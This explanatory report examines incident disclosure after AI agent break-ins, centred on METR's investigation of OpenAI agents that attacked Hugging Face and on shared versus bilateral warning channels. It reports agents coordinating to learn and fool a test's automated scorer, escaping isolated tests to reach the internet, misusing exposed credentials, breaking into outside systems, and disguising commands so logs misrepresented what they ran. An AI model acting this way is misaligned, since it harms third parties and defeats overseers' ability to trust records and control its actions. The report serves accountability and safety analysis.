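After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outside investigators examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

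They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They worked out from these that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. Some agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

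OpenAI limited METR's review to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the first notes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and repair plans. METR could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI's staff did not act on the earlier signs, which is at least as important to other developers.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR says OpenAI made no other redactions important to the report's conclusions, except those the report notes. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

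METR acknowledges that its staff knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to soften their criticism of it. The custodian of a voluntary database would face the same difficulty.

The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the log showed a different command from the one they had run. The disguises METR saw were small in scale, but a custodian that accepts transcripts as evidence should compare them with logs that the agent couldn't access.

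Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR for its own incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and it has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If METR or a similar body investigated several developers under terms like Anthropic's, it could compare their failures, and each developer would deal with only one outsider.

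### Did a direct notice replace a shared report?

None of the six cases shows bilateral channels undermining a shared database. The known notices went to organisations that had something to repair or investigate, and a public account usually followed soon after. OpenAI published one day after it told Hugging Face, and Anthropic published three days after it sent its July notices. In October, Anthropic and the Philadelphia police both went public two days after the police heard about the tip.

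Affected organisations disclosed some of the incidents themselves. Hugging Face publicly described the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach about two weeks after OpenAI's email. An affected organisation has to answer to its own users or voters, so a developer that notifies it can't count on secrecy. This type of bilateral channel seems more likely to lead to public disclosure than to prevent it.

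But this is weak evidence against displacement in general, because only disclosed incidents can be studied. If one developer privately warned a rival and told nobody else, the incident would not be in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic both take part in the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange. Either could have used it to warn the other members about these incidents, or could have decided not to because it had already called the one or two rivals it cared about. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened, because developers' private communications leave no public trace.

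No group of frontier developers is known to have shared incidents through a database without also having bilateral channels, so nobody can say how many more reports a database would have received without those channels. No industry exchange with a duty to report was available for the July incidents. The coalition behind SAFE published its draft on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

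The Forum could partly answer the question by letting an auditor see what its members submitted between May and October. If OpenAI told the Forum about the message board in May or June, for example, the shared channel worked better than the public record suggests. If OpenAI told one rival but not the Forum, that would be the first documented case among AI developers that looks like a bilateral channel displacing the shared one.

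### Could a shared warning have come in time?

A shared database might have prevented one incident, the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model, which happened in June according to the letter from Congress. The SAFE draft would require developers to report within four business days. If OpenAI had reported its agents' forbidden internet access to a shared database by that deadline, counting from 26 May, the report would have arrived by 1 June. Anthropic needed only a day to find its incidents once it started looking, so a similar search in early June could have revealed the open connection and prevented the break-in. The January break-in and at least one in April had already happened by then.

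This assumes that Anthropic would have taken the report seriously. In July, Anthropic was reacting to news that a rival's agents had broken into a well-known company. A report that some agents had got online during training would have been much less alarming, and OpenAI had that information and carried on. Anthropic's fault was also different, since its models used a connection that was already open, while OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. A useful warning would have had to be something like "check whether your isolated tests can reach the internet", with little detail about Artifactory.

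A direct warning would have been more useful to Hugging Face than a shared one. In May, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed online, and used some of them to create a repository and run a small program on the site. If OpenAI had traced this activity and told Hugging Face, the company would have had about six weeks to look for other exposed credentials before the July attack. That might not have been enough to prevent the attack, since OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two events, and the agents in July found another 14 sets of credentials and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

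A shared database wouldn't have helped OpenAI avoid the Medicare breach on 18 June, because OpenAI's own records already contained the relevant warnings. OpenAI's July announcement came three days after the false police tip, too late to prevent it.

Some of the visa applications are harder to excuse because Anthropic's model filed them in August, after OpenAI had announced its break-in and Anthropic had published its own. Anthropic had halted its cyber evaluations in July, but the visa forms came from a different kind of test. It turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing only after finding these cases. Anthropic had the warning in time but applied it too narrowly. A shared database would therefore need to describe the general fault, a test that can reach the real internet, as well as the particular break-in that revealed it.
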